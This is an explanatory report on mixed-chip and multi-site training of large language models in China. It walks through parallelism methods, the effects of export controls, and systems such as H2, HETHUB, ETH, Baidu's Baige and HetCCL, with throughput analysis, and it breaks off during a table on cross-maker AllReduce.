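# Mixed-chip and multi-site AI computing in China as an alternative to centralised training clusters

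## How large models are trained, and why Chinese developers mix chips and join sites

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes thousands of specialised processors weeks or months. The general word for these processors is accelerators, though Western writers mostly call them GPUs, Chinese papers often call them NPUs, and news reports call them cards. A developer normally buys accelerators of one type, installs them at one site and connects them with a fast dedicated network to form a cluster.

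Several Chinese laboratories, telecom operators and chip makers have departed from this pattern. In mixed-chip training, one model trains on accelerators of different types, usually from different makers. In multi-site training, one model trains on two or more clusters, with much slower links between them than within them. Both methods let a developer build a bigger computer from mismatched chips or separate sites, but training loses speed and takes more engineering work. The size of these drawbacks depends largely on what data the chips must exchange and how often.

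### Training and serving

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides each training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and predicts the next token at every position. In the backward pass, the software calculates the gradients, which show how the prediction error would change with each parameter. A chip's memory rarely holds the whole batch of text for a step, so the chip processes it in smaller portions (mini-batches) and adds up their gradients. The software updates the parameters after the whole batch has been processed. A step typically covers one to ten million tokens, so training on a trillion tokens takes between 100,000 and a million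 steps.

A small model can be trained on one chip. Avesani and colleagues ran GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 128 million parameters, on a single Nvidia L40S at roughly 105,000 tokens per second. They estimate that training a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens would take one chip more than three years. Memory is an even tighter limit. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter, and training needs four to ten times that for gradients and other working data. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a common Chinese accelerator, has 64 GB of memory, so this working data would fill 13 to 32 of these chips.

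Serving, also called inference, means using the finished model to answer requests. The parameters stay fixed, so there are no gradients to compute. The model reads the whole prompt at once, then produces its answer token by token. Copies of a served model don't need to exchange data, so an operator can run one copy on Huawei chips in one city and another on Nvidia chips elsewhere, with a program that routes requests between them. Copies in ordinary training can't run independently like this, because they must all hold the same parameters after every step.

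### Counting computation

A simple rule gives the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. These figures apply to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so only the active ones count.

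Training a model with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the Ascend 910B's peak rate at 376 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a thousand of these chips could in principle finish the run in 37 days.

In practice they could not, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak arithmetic that a run uses. At 40% utilisation the example takes about 92 days, and at 25% about 148. Meta reached 38–41% with Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of how hard it is to keep very large clusters busy. *AsyncHZP* (2025), a paper on a training method, reports 46% for a 36-billion-parameter model and 27% for a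 100-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on an unnamed non-GPU accelerator. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman described utilisation on large Huawei clusters as historically poor.

Many of the systems papers report a speed-up over a baseline instead of utilisation. If the baseline was slow, a system can lose very little performance when it spreads a run over more hardware and still have low utilisation.

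### Three ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Before each update, the chips add up their gradients so that all copies change in the same way. They do this with AllReduce, an operation in which each chip contributes a set of numbers and receives the sum. AllReduce is a type of collective communication, in which many chips exchange or combine data.

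The amount of traffic depends on how the software carries out the AllReduce. If each of *p* chips sent its *M* bytes of gradients to every other chip, it would send (*p* − 1) × *M* bytes. The usual method arranges the chips in a ring, cuts the data into *p* pieces and passes partial sums from neighbour to neighbour. Each chip then sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes, which is less than twice the original data however many chips take part. With eight chips and 256 MB of gradients per chip, each chip sends 448 MB using the ring, compared with 1,792 MB if it sent its gradients to every other chip. However, the ring needs 2(*p* − 1) rounds, one after another. A tree-shaped exchange needs only about 2 log₂ *p*, so it suits small messages, where the delay of each round matters more than the volume.

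Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers, the blocks of computation that every token passes through in turn. A model with 96 layers might run as eight stages of 12. Each stage sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage, and gradients return the same way during the backward pass. Later stages wait for work at the start and earlier ones at the end. To shorten the wait, developers split the mini-batch into micro-batches and feed them through one after another. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the idle time in a simple schedule is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful computing time. For eight stages, that is 88% with eight micro-batches and 11% with 64.

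Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Each chip computes its slice, and the chips then combine their partial results with an AllReduce, twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Computation in that layer cannot continue until each exchange is complete.

Avesani and colleagues worked out the traffic of each method for their 128-million-parameter model on eight chips:

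| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | Size and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model | Gradients, combined across all copies | 256 MB, once per training step |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of consecutive layers | Activations forward and gradients back, to neighbouring stages only | 50 MB in each direction per mini-batch |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer | Partial results, combined across all chips that share the layer | 50 MB, every 1.5 ms in the forward pass and every 3 ms in the backward pass |

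The model is tiny by current standards, and the three kinds of traffic grow differently in larger models. Gradient traffic rises in proportion to the parameter count, while the other two depend on batch size, text length and layer width. The order of frequency stays the same, and it also carries over to serving. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) compared four-way splits of three Llama models and found the most traffic under tensor parallelism and the least under pipeline parallelism.

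### Why the usual answer is one site and one chip

Large runs combine all three methods, in a layout that follows from the table. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) recommends tensor parallelism among the chips of one server, where the links are fastest, and pipeline parallelism across servers once a model is too large for one server. Data parallelism then copies this arrangement as many times as the cluster has room for.

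Tensor parallelism does not work over long distances. Light takes about 0.6 ms to cover 120 km of optical fibre, and the chips in the example above need to complete an exchange every 1.5 ms. Each exchange around a ring crosses the gap several times, and extra bandwidth does not shorten the delay. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a system from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications for training across data centres, therefore keeps tensor traffic inside each server and sends only pipeline traffic between sites.

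Data parallelism has the opposite problem, because it exchanges data rarely but in very large volumes. Li and colleagues estimate that one exchange of a 100-billion-parameter model between clusters is about 400 GB. Sending that over a 10 Gbps link takes more than five minutes, while the thousand chips in the earlier example would compute a step of four million tokens in about 16 seconds. Exchanging after every step would therefore leave the chips idle for most of the run. The common solution is two-stage optimisation, known as DiLoCo after the original method. Each cluster trains alone for many steps, and an outer step then combines the resulting changes to the model. The clusters' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so this method changes the training procedure itself as well as the communication between clusters.

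Identical chips matter because every exchange waits for the slowest participant, so even mild differences in speed slow training. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, studied a cluster of Ascend 910B2 and 910B3 chips, two grades of the same Huawei processor. The 910B2 computes about 1.2 times as fast but has no more memory. Existing software tries to balance the work by giving faster chips more layers, but the extra layers soon exceed their memory. Under the two existing systems they tested, the slowest chip took about 1.3 times as long as the fastest on a model of 350 million parameters and about 1.9 times as long at 175 billion, which left up to 32% of the computing power idle. Layers are also too large a unit for fine adjustments, since moving one into or out of a five-layer stage changes that stage's load by 20%.

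Their remedy is to run several separate pipelines and give the faster ones more of the batch, since a larger share of data takes longer to process but needs no more memory. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, the gap between the slowest and fastest shrank to a factor of between 1.09 and 1.17. Software can therefore do a good deal to reduce the problem of unequal speed, at least within one family of chips.

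Mixing chips from different makers adds problems that load balancing cannot fix. Each maker supplies its own library for collective communication (Nvidia's is NCCL, Huawei's HCCL), and Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *HetCCL* that these libraries cannot work with one another. The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different chips, because makers lay out data and add up long sums in different orders. It helps that buyers get accelerators as complete servers with uniform hardware inside. The most demanding traffic can therefore stay within one maker's equipment, and only exchanges between servers have to cross between makes.

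### What "heterogeneous" and "distributed" mean

Both words cover several different things in this literature, and a result for one need not hold for another.

"Heterogeneous" can mean that a single run uses chips from different makers. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls this "hyper-heterogeneous". The word can also mean different generations or grades of chip from one maker, as with the two Ascend chips above. Tang and colleagues give a good reason for distinguishing the two. Within one maker's range, the newer chip is usually better in every respect and the software is shared. Chips from different makers may have no clear ranking. In their comparison, one chip has 96 GB of memory and performs 182 trillion operations per second, while another has 32 GB and performs 512 trillion. In supercomputing, "heterogeneous" often describes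 a machine that combines general-purpose processors with accelerators, or scientific simulation with AI work. The accelerators in such a machine may all be identical.

Running the same model on many kinds of chip is different from making those chips work together on one run. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* reports that when the Chinese company SenseTime released its SenseNova Loop-9B model in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chip makers had it working on their hardware the same day. That is evidence only that the model is portable. The same article reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, regards compatibility between different chips as a major obstacle.

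"Distributed" has an even wider range of meanings. Machine-learning engineers use it for any run on more than one chip, including eight chips in one box. Here the relevant meaning is one training run spread over several sites, as in *Di-PS* and *GeoPipe*. The word also describes a scheduler that sends many separate jobs to several sites, with each job running entirely at one site. The links between sites then carry only input data and results, so none of the difficulties above arise.

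Clusters mostly run separate jobs. Li and colleagues cite a workload study in which over 98% of language-model jobs needed fewer than 100 accelerators, typically for evaluation, debugging or the later stages of training. A network of scattered clusters can therefore be busy and useful without ever hosting a multi-site training run. The combined capacity of its sites measures total supply, but can be a very poor guide to the largest model anyone could train on the network.

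### Why Chinese developers do it

US export rules bar Nvidia's best chips from China, and in late 2026 Washington also made it much harder for Chinese firms to rent them in data centres abroad. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing comes from chips rented this way and another fifth from smuggled chips, while Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington allows. Domestic production has not filled the gap. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by late August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*).

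The engineering papers describe this as "supply constraints", mainly meaning that no single chip may be available in sufficient numbers. Tang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both give limited production capacity as a reason to mix chips from different makers. Market figures support this. About four million accelerators were shipped in China in 2025, according to a count cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million, Huawei 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000 and the American company AMD 160,000, while other Chinese makers supplied 116,000 or fewer each. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR in 2026, but this is expected to fall short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Many developers compete for each maker's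 output, so few can get a large set of matching chips even when the national total is substantial.

Organisations would have another reason to mix chips even without export controls. They buy chips over several years, and the older ones lose much of their value if they cannot work alongside the new. Renting does not solve this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, cloud customers struggle to get many identical servers at the same time. Tang and colleagues similarly note that teams sharing a company cluster do not have to wait for a block of identical machines if they can use whatever hardware is available.

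The papers give partly different reasons for joining sites. Li and colleagues argue that large uniform clusters are scarce, that several small ones cost less to network, and that electricity and cooling limit how many chips one data centre can hold. Dai and colleagues also cite the electricity and cooling limits, and they add privacy, since a company could keep the layers that handle its data on its own premises and rent chips elsewhere for the rest.

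The power argument also applies outside China. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts the largest training runs of its time well above 100 megawatts, and names OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre. Both companies could buy the best chips on the market and still split their runs, so multi-site training in China is probably not just a result of chip shortages. Mixing chips from different makers within one run looks much more like a result of those shortages.

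## One model trained on four types of chip: Shanghai AI Laboratory's H2

H2 trains one language model on up to four types of chip at once. Tang and colleagues tested it with a 100-billion-parameter model on mixtures of 768 to 2,432 chips. They call the chips A, B, C and D instead of naming them, and give their speeds only as ranges relative to the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020 that peaks at 312 trillion operations per second.

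| Chip | Peak rate relative to an A100 | Memory | Error in the loss test (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 times | 96 GB | 0.391% |
| B | 0.5 to 1 times | 64 GB | 0.477% |
| C | Less than 0.5 times | 32 GB | 0.584% |
| D | 1.5 to 2 times | 32 GB | 1.215% |

D is by far the fastest chip but has a third of A's memory, so dividing the work evenly would waste either speed or memory. The makers' software also differs, and the same operator, a basic calculation in a neural network, does not give exactly the same result on every chip. H2 has four parts. DiTorch handles the software and numerical differences, DiComm moves data between chips, HeteroPP divides the model among them, and HeteroAuto chooses the division.

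### One program and nearly the same results

Developers write most training programs with PyTorch, an open-source library. Chip makers often supply their own adaptations of it, but the same command can behave differently between them. DiTorch puts a common layer between PyTorch and the chips. One part of this layer manages memory and starts work on each chip, and another translates more than 300 standard operators into each maker's own versions. To use it, a developer only has to add one line to an existing program.

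Numerical differences are harder to deal with. DiTorch includes tools that compare operators one by one, and Tang and colleagues then compared whole training runs. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each type of chip and on A100s, with the same data. At each step they recorded the loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce, and calculated

mean relative error = (1/300) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

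where yᵢ is the loss on the A100 at step i and ŷᵢ is the loss on the other chip. They set the pass mark at 1.5%. All four chips passed, although D's error was about three times A's.

This is a fairly weak test. A long training run has 100,000 steps or more, and an average over 300 steps cannot show whether a gap is stable or growing. Each type of chip also trained separately, so the test does not cover a run in which small errors pass from one type to another. The test is good evidence against gross faults in the operators, but little more. For the 100-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues report training speeds but no finished model, so it is still unknown how well a model trained on such a mixture would perform.

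### Where different chips meet

In HeteroPP, every pipeline stage contains only one type of chip, so different types never share a layer or sum gradients together. They exchange data only when one stage passes activations to the next or receives gradients back from it.

The main reason is engineering effort. A transfer between stages involves only a sender and a receiver, while an AllReduce involves every chip in a group. A fast AllReduce also has to suit each maker's software and the wiring inside each type of server, so it becomes harder to build with every added chip type. HetCCL, a later library, is designed to run AllReduce across different types of chip.

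Pipeline transfers are also small. In H2's model, a micro-batch is one sequence of 4,096 tokens, and each token carries 8,192 two-byte numbers, so each transfer is 67 MB. DiComm moved data between chips A and B at up to 9.56 GB per second per chip, and at that rate a transfer takes about 7 ms. Chip A's throughput when training the model alone implies that each stage spent about 0.4 seconds on a micro-batch. The chips can therefore overlap most of the transfer time with computation.

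DiComm can transfer the data in two ways. The slower one copies data from the first chip into its server's main memory, sends it over the network to the other server's main memory, and copies it from there to the second chip. This works with almost any chip. The faster one uses RDMA, which lets network cards read and write memory without involving the processor. Each chip registers part of its memory with the network card, so data travels directly from one chip to the other. Compared with the slower route over ordinary TCP/IP, this cut latency by a factor of 9.94 on average, with a range of 1.79 to 16 depending on message size.

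The transfer rate also depends on which network card a chip uses, because a server has several and some are closer to a given chip than others. With eight chips sending at once, using the nearest card raised the rate from 5.51 to 9.56 GB per second per chip between A and B, and from 5.23 to 9.91 between B and D.

### Why large-memory chips go first

Each pipeline stage has to keep the activations of a micro-batch until its gradients come back. The last stage can start the backward pass immediately, so it holds the activations of one micro-batch at a time. The first stage starts on other micro-batches while it waits for one to travel through the whole pipeline and back, so in a three-stage pipeline it holds the activations of about three at once. HeteroPP therefore assigns the early stages to the chips with the most memory.

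If a stage still doesn't have enough memory, it can use activation recomputation, which discards most activations after the forward pass and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. This saves a lot of memory but repeats up to one forward pass, which is up to a third more arithmetic by the operation counts given earlier.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the method with 16 chips of type A, 4 of type B and a model of 18 layers:

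| Stage | Chips | Layers | Chips sharing each layer | Copies of the stage | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 A | 8 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 A | 6 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 4 B | 4 | 2 | 2 | No |

The A chips have more memory, so they take the first two stages. Stage 1 still needs recomputation because it holds the most micro-batches and the most layers. Stage 2 has as many chips as stage 1 but fewer layers. It splits each layer among four chips, which reduces the memory needed on each chip but adds tensor traffic. The four B chips handle the last four layers, where they store little and can skip recomputation.

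This layout slightly complicates the transfer between stages 2 and 3, because four chips share a layer on one side and two on the other. In H2, each sending chip transmits a different slice of the activations, so no data crosses the network twice. The receiving chips then exchange slices over the faster links inside their own server.

### How HeteroAuto chooses a layout

With over a thousand chips, there are far too many possible layouts to try on real hardware. HeteroAuto first measures how long each type of chip takes to process one layer, and how much memory the layer needs, under various settings. It then estimates the time per training step for each candidate layout:

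T = maxᵢ ( b × Cᵢ + Uᵢ + α × Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cⱼ )

Here *b* is the number of micro-batches that go through the pipeline in one step. *Cᵢ* is the time stage *i* takes to process one micro-batch, forward and backward, including any recomputation. *Uᵢ* is the time stage *i* takes to update its parameters, plus the time for any gradient exchange that does not overlap with computation. The last term is the wait while the pipeline fills and empties. The coefficient α is 1 for the ordinary schedule that H2 uses and 0 for newer schedules that nearly eliminate the wait. HeteroAuto searches for the layout with the smallest *T*.

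The formula uses the maximum because the slowest stage limits how fast each step can finish. Suppose three stages take 10, 10 and 12 ms per micro-batch, there are 32 micro-batches, and updates take no time. The step then takes 32 × 12 + 10 + 10 = 404 ms. If the same total work were spread evenly, at 10.67 ms per stage, the step would take 363 ms. Having one stage 20% slower than the others makes the step 11% longer than it would be with an even split.

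The stage time can be broken down further:

Cᵢ = layers per stage × (forward + backward + rᵢ × recomputation)

The times in brackets are for one layer, and *rᵢ* is 1 if the stage uses recomputation and 0 otherwise. HeteroAuto can therefore compare a layout that puts fewer layers on a chip with one that puts more layers on it and uses recomputation.

Some rules keep the search short. All stages of one chip type get the same number of layers and the same tensor split, the split must be a power of two and fit within a server's fast links, and the layout must fit in memory. A second pass divides large groups of identical chips into subgroups, which may have different settings. Searches for mixtures of 768, 1,024 and 1,408 chips took 0.62, 5.48 and 12.29 seconds. Tang and colleagues cite 600 seconds for Metis, an earlier system, with only 64 chips of two types.

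### Speed compared with separate clusters

For a baseline, Tang and colleagues trained the 100-billion-parameter model on 256 chips of each type separately, with a batch of 2 million tokens:

| Chip | Tokens per chip per second | Pipeline stages | Copies of the model | Chips sharing each layer | Memory workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 136.9 | 16 | 4 | 4 | None |
| B | 143.7 | 16 | 4 | 4 | Recomputation |
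| C | 46.2 | 32 | 2 | 4 | Recomputation |
| D | 99.5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | Some data kept in the server's main memory |

They then combined the groups and divided the total throughput by the sum of the baselines. A ratio of 100% means the mixed cluster processes as much text per second as its parts would separately. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Mixed cluster | Batch | Share of the sum of the parts | Total tokens per second |
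|---|---|---|---|
| 768 chips (A, B, C) | 2 million tokens | 89.56% | 75,000 |
| 768 chips (A, B, C) | 6 million tokens | 109.03% | 91,000 |
| 1,024 chips (A, B, C, D) | 2 million tokens | 77.45% | 85,000 |
| 1,024 chips (A, B, C, D) | 8 million tokens | 104.29% | 114,000 |

The claim of "superlinear" speed-up is based on the results above 100%. The highest ratio in any experiment was 16.37% above the sum of the parts.

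They also removed parts of H2 one at a time, on a mixture of 384 A and 1,024 B chips. Dividing the layers evenly made each step 26.4% longer. Sending data through main memory over TCP added 10.1%, removing the method for passing slices between stages added 4.8%, and removing the fine-grained overlap of communication and computation added 1.8%. Uneven pipeline division was therefore the most valuable part. Chips A and B have almost the same throughput when they train separately, so the benefit probably comes as much from matching the work to each chip's memory as to its speed.

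### Why the mixture can beat the sum of its parts

A plausible explanation for the gain above 100% is that the baseline chips had to train the whole model with too little memory. In the extreme case, Chip D processed 99.5 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 60 trillion operations per second, or only 10–13% of its peak. Chip A, which has plenty of memory, reached about 82 trillion, or 45% of the 182 trillion that Tang and colleagues give as its peak.

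In a mixed pipeline, chip A can take the early stages, which need a lot of memory, and chip B can move to later ones and stop recomputing. Chip B could then do up to a third more useful work. That alone could raise the three-chip total by almost 15%, more than the 9% that H2 gained. Anyone training this model on these chips can benefit, but the gain doesn't extend to mixed clusters in general, and chips that already have enough memory would gain much less.

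The gain also depends on batch size. Adding chips lengthens the pipeline, which then needs more micro-batches to keep every stage busy. If the mixed runs kept the layout that chips A and B used separately, with four copies of the model and four chips sharing each layer, the pipeline would grow from 16 stages to 48 with 768 chips and to 64 with 1,024. A batch of 2 million tokens gives each copy about 128 micro-batches. Waiting, calculated with the earlier formula (*p* − 1)/*m*, would rise from 12% of useful computing time to 37% and 49%. The larger batches would bring it back to about 12%. On this estimate, keeping the smaller batch should reduce throughput by 18% with 768 chips and 25% with 1,024. The measured losses were 18% and 26%, so pipeline waiting could account for nearly all of the loss.

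Tang and colleagues enlarged the batch in proportion to the number of chips, which is reasonable, as developers often do the same when they expand a uniform cluster. But a larger batch would have helped the baselines too, by shortening their waits. If each separate group had also used the larger batch, the same formula suggests that H2's ratios would drop from 109% to about 101% and from 104% to about 97%. That would still be a good result, since mixing chips would sacrifice almost no performance, but it would no longer be meaningfully superlinear.

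A larger batch also has a drawback, since a model trained with 8 million tokens per batch gets a quarter as many updates from the same text as with 2 million. Batches this large are normal in large runs, but a developer who needs a smaller one would get much less from the extra chips. At 2 million tokens, adding 256 D chips to the three-type cluster raised throughput by about 9,600 tokens per second, while the same chips would process about 25,500 on their own.

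### How much training the mixture could do

The best four-type result, 114,000 tokens per second, is equivalent to

114,000 × 6 × 10¹¹ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

That is about what 550 A100s would deliver at 40% utilisation. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would take the 1,024 chips about 200 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly eight times as large, would take more than four and a half years, even with no failures or interruptions.

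The largest mixture, with 384 A and 2,048 B chips, would be faster, and could finish 10²⁵ FLOP in about 16 months if it matched the best ratio in any of the experiments. H2 therefore shows that a developer can use different chips together efficiently, but these clusters were too small to finish a run of that size in a reasonable time. A uniform cluster would also have been better where one was available. If throughput scaled in proportion, 1,024 B chips would process about 147,000 tokens per second, 29% more than the four-type mixture. The laboratory later trained a model with the same dimensions across several sites, which Li and colleagues describe in *Di-PS*.

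### HETHUB and ETH

A year before H2, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HETHUB*, described a similar system from the Chinese company Infinigence-AI, Tsinghua University, China Mobile and others. Like H2, it divided a pipeline unevenly between makers, kept each stage to one type of chip and searched for a good division automatically. Data could travel between chips through main memory or directly, but the direct route required every maker to adapt its chips to a common protocol. Xu and colleagues recognised that numerical differences might affect the trained model, but they concentrated on communication and the division of work.

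The main test trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 128 AMD chips and 640 chips of an unnamed type. When each type trained separately, the AMD chips ran at 93.81 trillion operations per second each and the unnamed chips at 48.08 trillion. The weighted average is 55.7 trillion per chip, which the mixture would have reached if mixing caused no slowdown. The mixture reached 51.11 trillion, or 91.75% of that. Dividing the layers unevenly cut the step time from 507 to 412 ms.

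The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 97.49%, comes from a different cluster than the 768-chip one described just before it. That cluster combined AMD chips with a type that uses Huawei's HCCL library and is therefore presumably an Ascend. The two types had similar utilisation when they trained separately, 38.9% and 35.3%, so they were easier to combine. The 91.75% result is the better guide to mixing chips of very different speeds, and the more natural comparison with H2.

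Developers of another framework make a similar claim on OpenDev, a site that hosts open-source projects. They report a ratio of 95% for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on Nvidia chips and four other types. These models are small, and the figure is self-reported.

ETH, the system described earlier for mixed grades of Ascend chip, mainly divides the batch unevenly instead of the layers. In one layout that Yu and colleagues describe, 32 Ascend 910B2 chips formed one pipeline and 32 910B4 chips another. The 910B2 pipeline processed 680 of the 1,024 samples in each batch, and the 910B4 pipeline processed 344. The 910B2's peak rate is only 1.34 times that of the 910B4, but it has twice the memory, 64 GB against 32 GB. The 910B4 pipeline had to recompute some activations, which probably helps explain why it got only about half as much data.

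In this method, the pipelines must add up their gradients after every step, even though they may have divided the same layers differently. ETH cuts the gradients into matching blocks before the AllReduce. In tests, this made the exchange 1.38 to 1.71 times as fast as handling each tensor (a single array of parameters) separately.

Overall, ETH trained up to twice as fast as HexiScale and up to 1.84 times as fast as Metis, two systems that balance work by moving layers. The models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest cluster had 1,024 chips. These speedups cannot be compared with H2's ratios, because they measure ETH against other software, while H2's ratios compare a mixture of chips with its own parts. ETH's numerical evidence is stronger than H2's in one respect, because Yu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on a real mixture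 of 910B2 and 910B3 chips, and the loss differed by about 0.1% from a run on 910B3 chips alone.

However, all the Ascend chips come from Huawei and can share its communication library. ETH's tests on Nvidia hardware likewise combined two Nvidia chips. Using the same method with chips from different makers would require a fast AllReduce between them, which H2 avoids needing. ETH is therefore an improvement for buyers with several grades or generations of one maker's chips, while H2 addresses the harder case of chips with no common software.

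### Baidu's claims for Baige

Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, says its Baige computing platform can also train one model on chips from different makers. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said so on an earnings call and added that the platform worked efficiently with hundreds or thousands of GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Baidu claims it can train AI models using mixed GPU clusters*. A summary of a Baidu article, Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *How Multi‑Chip Heterogeneous Clusters Power Next‑Gen Large Model Training*, gives efficiencies of 97% with about a hundred chips and 95% with about a thousand.

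A second summary, BestHub's *How to Build and Accelerate Multi‑Chip AI Clusters for Large‑Model Training*, defines these figures as the share of the chips' theoretical peak. That can't be right, because Xu and colleagues measured only 56.4% even on Nvidia chips alone. In the summary's own example, Nvidia chips worth 100 units of computing power and Chinese chips worth 80 together deliver 180 × 0.97 = 174.6 units, so the percentage is actually a ratio to the sum of the parts, as in H2 and HETHUB.

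The claim is plausible if read that way. Baige's method, as described, is also familiar. It sends data between Nvidia and Ascend groups through main memory and searches automatically for a good division of the work. BestHub's *How Baidu’s Baige 4.0 Architecture Redefines AI Compute Efficiency* puts the loss from this route at no more than 5%, compared with the 10.1% that Tang and colleagues measured for a similar route in H2. But none of these accounts gives the model, the batch size or the number of each type of chip, and H2's results show how much batch size alone can change the ratio. Baidu does not appear to have published a test report that would settle whether the claim is true.

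Baidu has more directly documented training on one type of chip at a time. Baidu Baige (2026) describes LoongForge, an open-source training framework that has run on clusters of several thousand Nvidia chips or Baidu's own Kunlun chips. The framework lets developers move a model between the two makers' chips without maintaining two versions of the code, but it does not combine the chips in one run. In November 2025, Baidu announced that it had trained a multimodal model on 5,000 chips and was expanding the cluster to more than 10,000. According to Yicai's *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year*, that cluster used only Kunlun P800 chips.

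## Moving data between different makers' chips: HetCCL

HetCCL is a library that makes it possible to run an AllReduce across different makers' chips, which H2 avoids doing. Wang and colleagues, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peking University and other institutions, described it in May 2026 and tested it on Nvidia A800s and chips from three unnamed makers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same name to a separate library for Nvidia and AMD chips, and Hei, Li and colleagues work on the same general problem in the similarly named *HeteCCL*.

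### Why the makers' libraries don't work together

A library such as Nvidia's NCCL or AMD's RCCL consists mostly of small programs that run on the accelerator, where they schedule and start the transfers and do the additions. Each maker writes these programs in its own programming system (CUDA for Nvidia, ROCm for AMD) and tunes them to its own hardware. This makes them fast, but NCCL's programs can't run on an AMD chip, and the two libraries have no common procedure for dividing up an AllReduce. PyTorch can use either library, but only on a cluster made up of that maker's chips.

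General-purpose libraries such as Gloo and OpenMPI work across different makers' chips, but they were originally written for ordinary processors, so they route all data through the servers' main memory, like the slower of DiComm's two methods. When Wang and colleagues timed 2 GB transfers, copying data into and out of main memory took on average more than 3.8 times as long as the two copies inside accelerator memory that a direct transfer needs.

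HetCCL relies on RDMA networking. Servers from different makers differ mostly on the inside, but they all use RDMA, with the same standard commands, to communicate with each other.

### Control on the processor, data on the accelerator

HetCCL keeps the data on the accelerators and uses the server's main processor only to control the transfer. For each connection, it reserves 64 MB of accelerator memory that the network card can read and write directly, divided into 4 MB pieces. A helper program on the processor has the accelerator copy the first piece of data into this area, checks that the copy has finished and triggers the network card to send it. A matching program on the other server waits for the piece to arrive and has it copied to its destination. Meanwhile, the sender copies the next piece.

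The accelerator also needs a signal that a transfer has finished, or it might start a calculation on data that has not arrived. HetCCL therefore puts a placeholder in the accelerator's work queue, and later tasks wait behind it until the helper program confirms that the transfer is complete.

This requires only basic functions from each maker, such as allocating memory, copying data and checking the queue. Wang and colleagues could therefore support eight makers, including some that do not publish their code or server wiring. HetCCL plugs into PyTorch, so developers don't have to change their training programs.

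Processor control adds some delay. Wang and colleagues estimate a fixed delay of 0.10 to 0.40 ms per transfer, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 ms for the makers' own libraries and 1.73 ms for Gloo. This delay is negligible for transfers of many megabytes, like those between H2's pipeline stages, but would matter for frequent small messages.

### One AllReduce across two makers

Direct transfers are enough for pipeline parallelism, and Tang and colleagues had already built them into H2 with DiComm, but an AllReduce also has to add numbers together. Developers could write a small addition program for each type of chip, but some makers offer no open programming system to write it in. The main processor could do the additions, but then the data would have to leave the accelerator again.

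Nearly every maker does supply a library that can add up numbers held on *different* chips of its own. HetCCL arranges the data so that this is the only kind of addition it needs. Suppose makers A and B have two chips each, and every chip holds two gradients:

| Step | What happens | Maker A's chips | Maker B's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Each chip holds its own gradients | A1: (1, 2); A2: (3, 4) | B1: (5, 6); B2: (7, 8) |
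| 1 | Each maker's library adds up its own chips' gradients and leaves one sum on each chip | A1: (4, –); A2: (–, 6) | B1: (12, –); B2: (–, 14) |
| 2 | B1 sends its 12 to A2, and A2 sends its 6 to B1 | A1: (4, –); A2: (12, –) | B1: (–, 6); B2: (–, 14) |
| 3 | Each maker's library adds the two partial sums it now has | A1: (16, –) | B2: (–, 20) |
| 4 | The two makers' chips exchange the finished sums | A1: (16, –); A2: (–, 20) | B1: (16, –); B2: (–, 20) |
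| 5 | Each maker's library copies the sums to all its chips | Both: (16, 20) | Both: (16, 20) |

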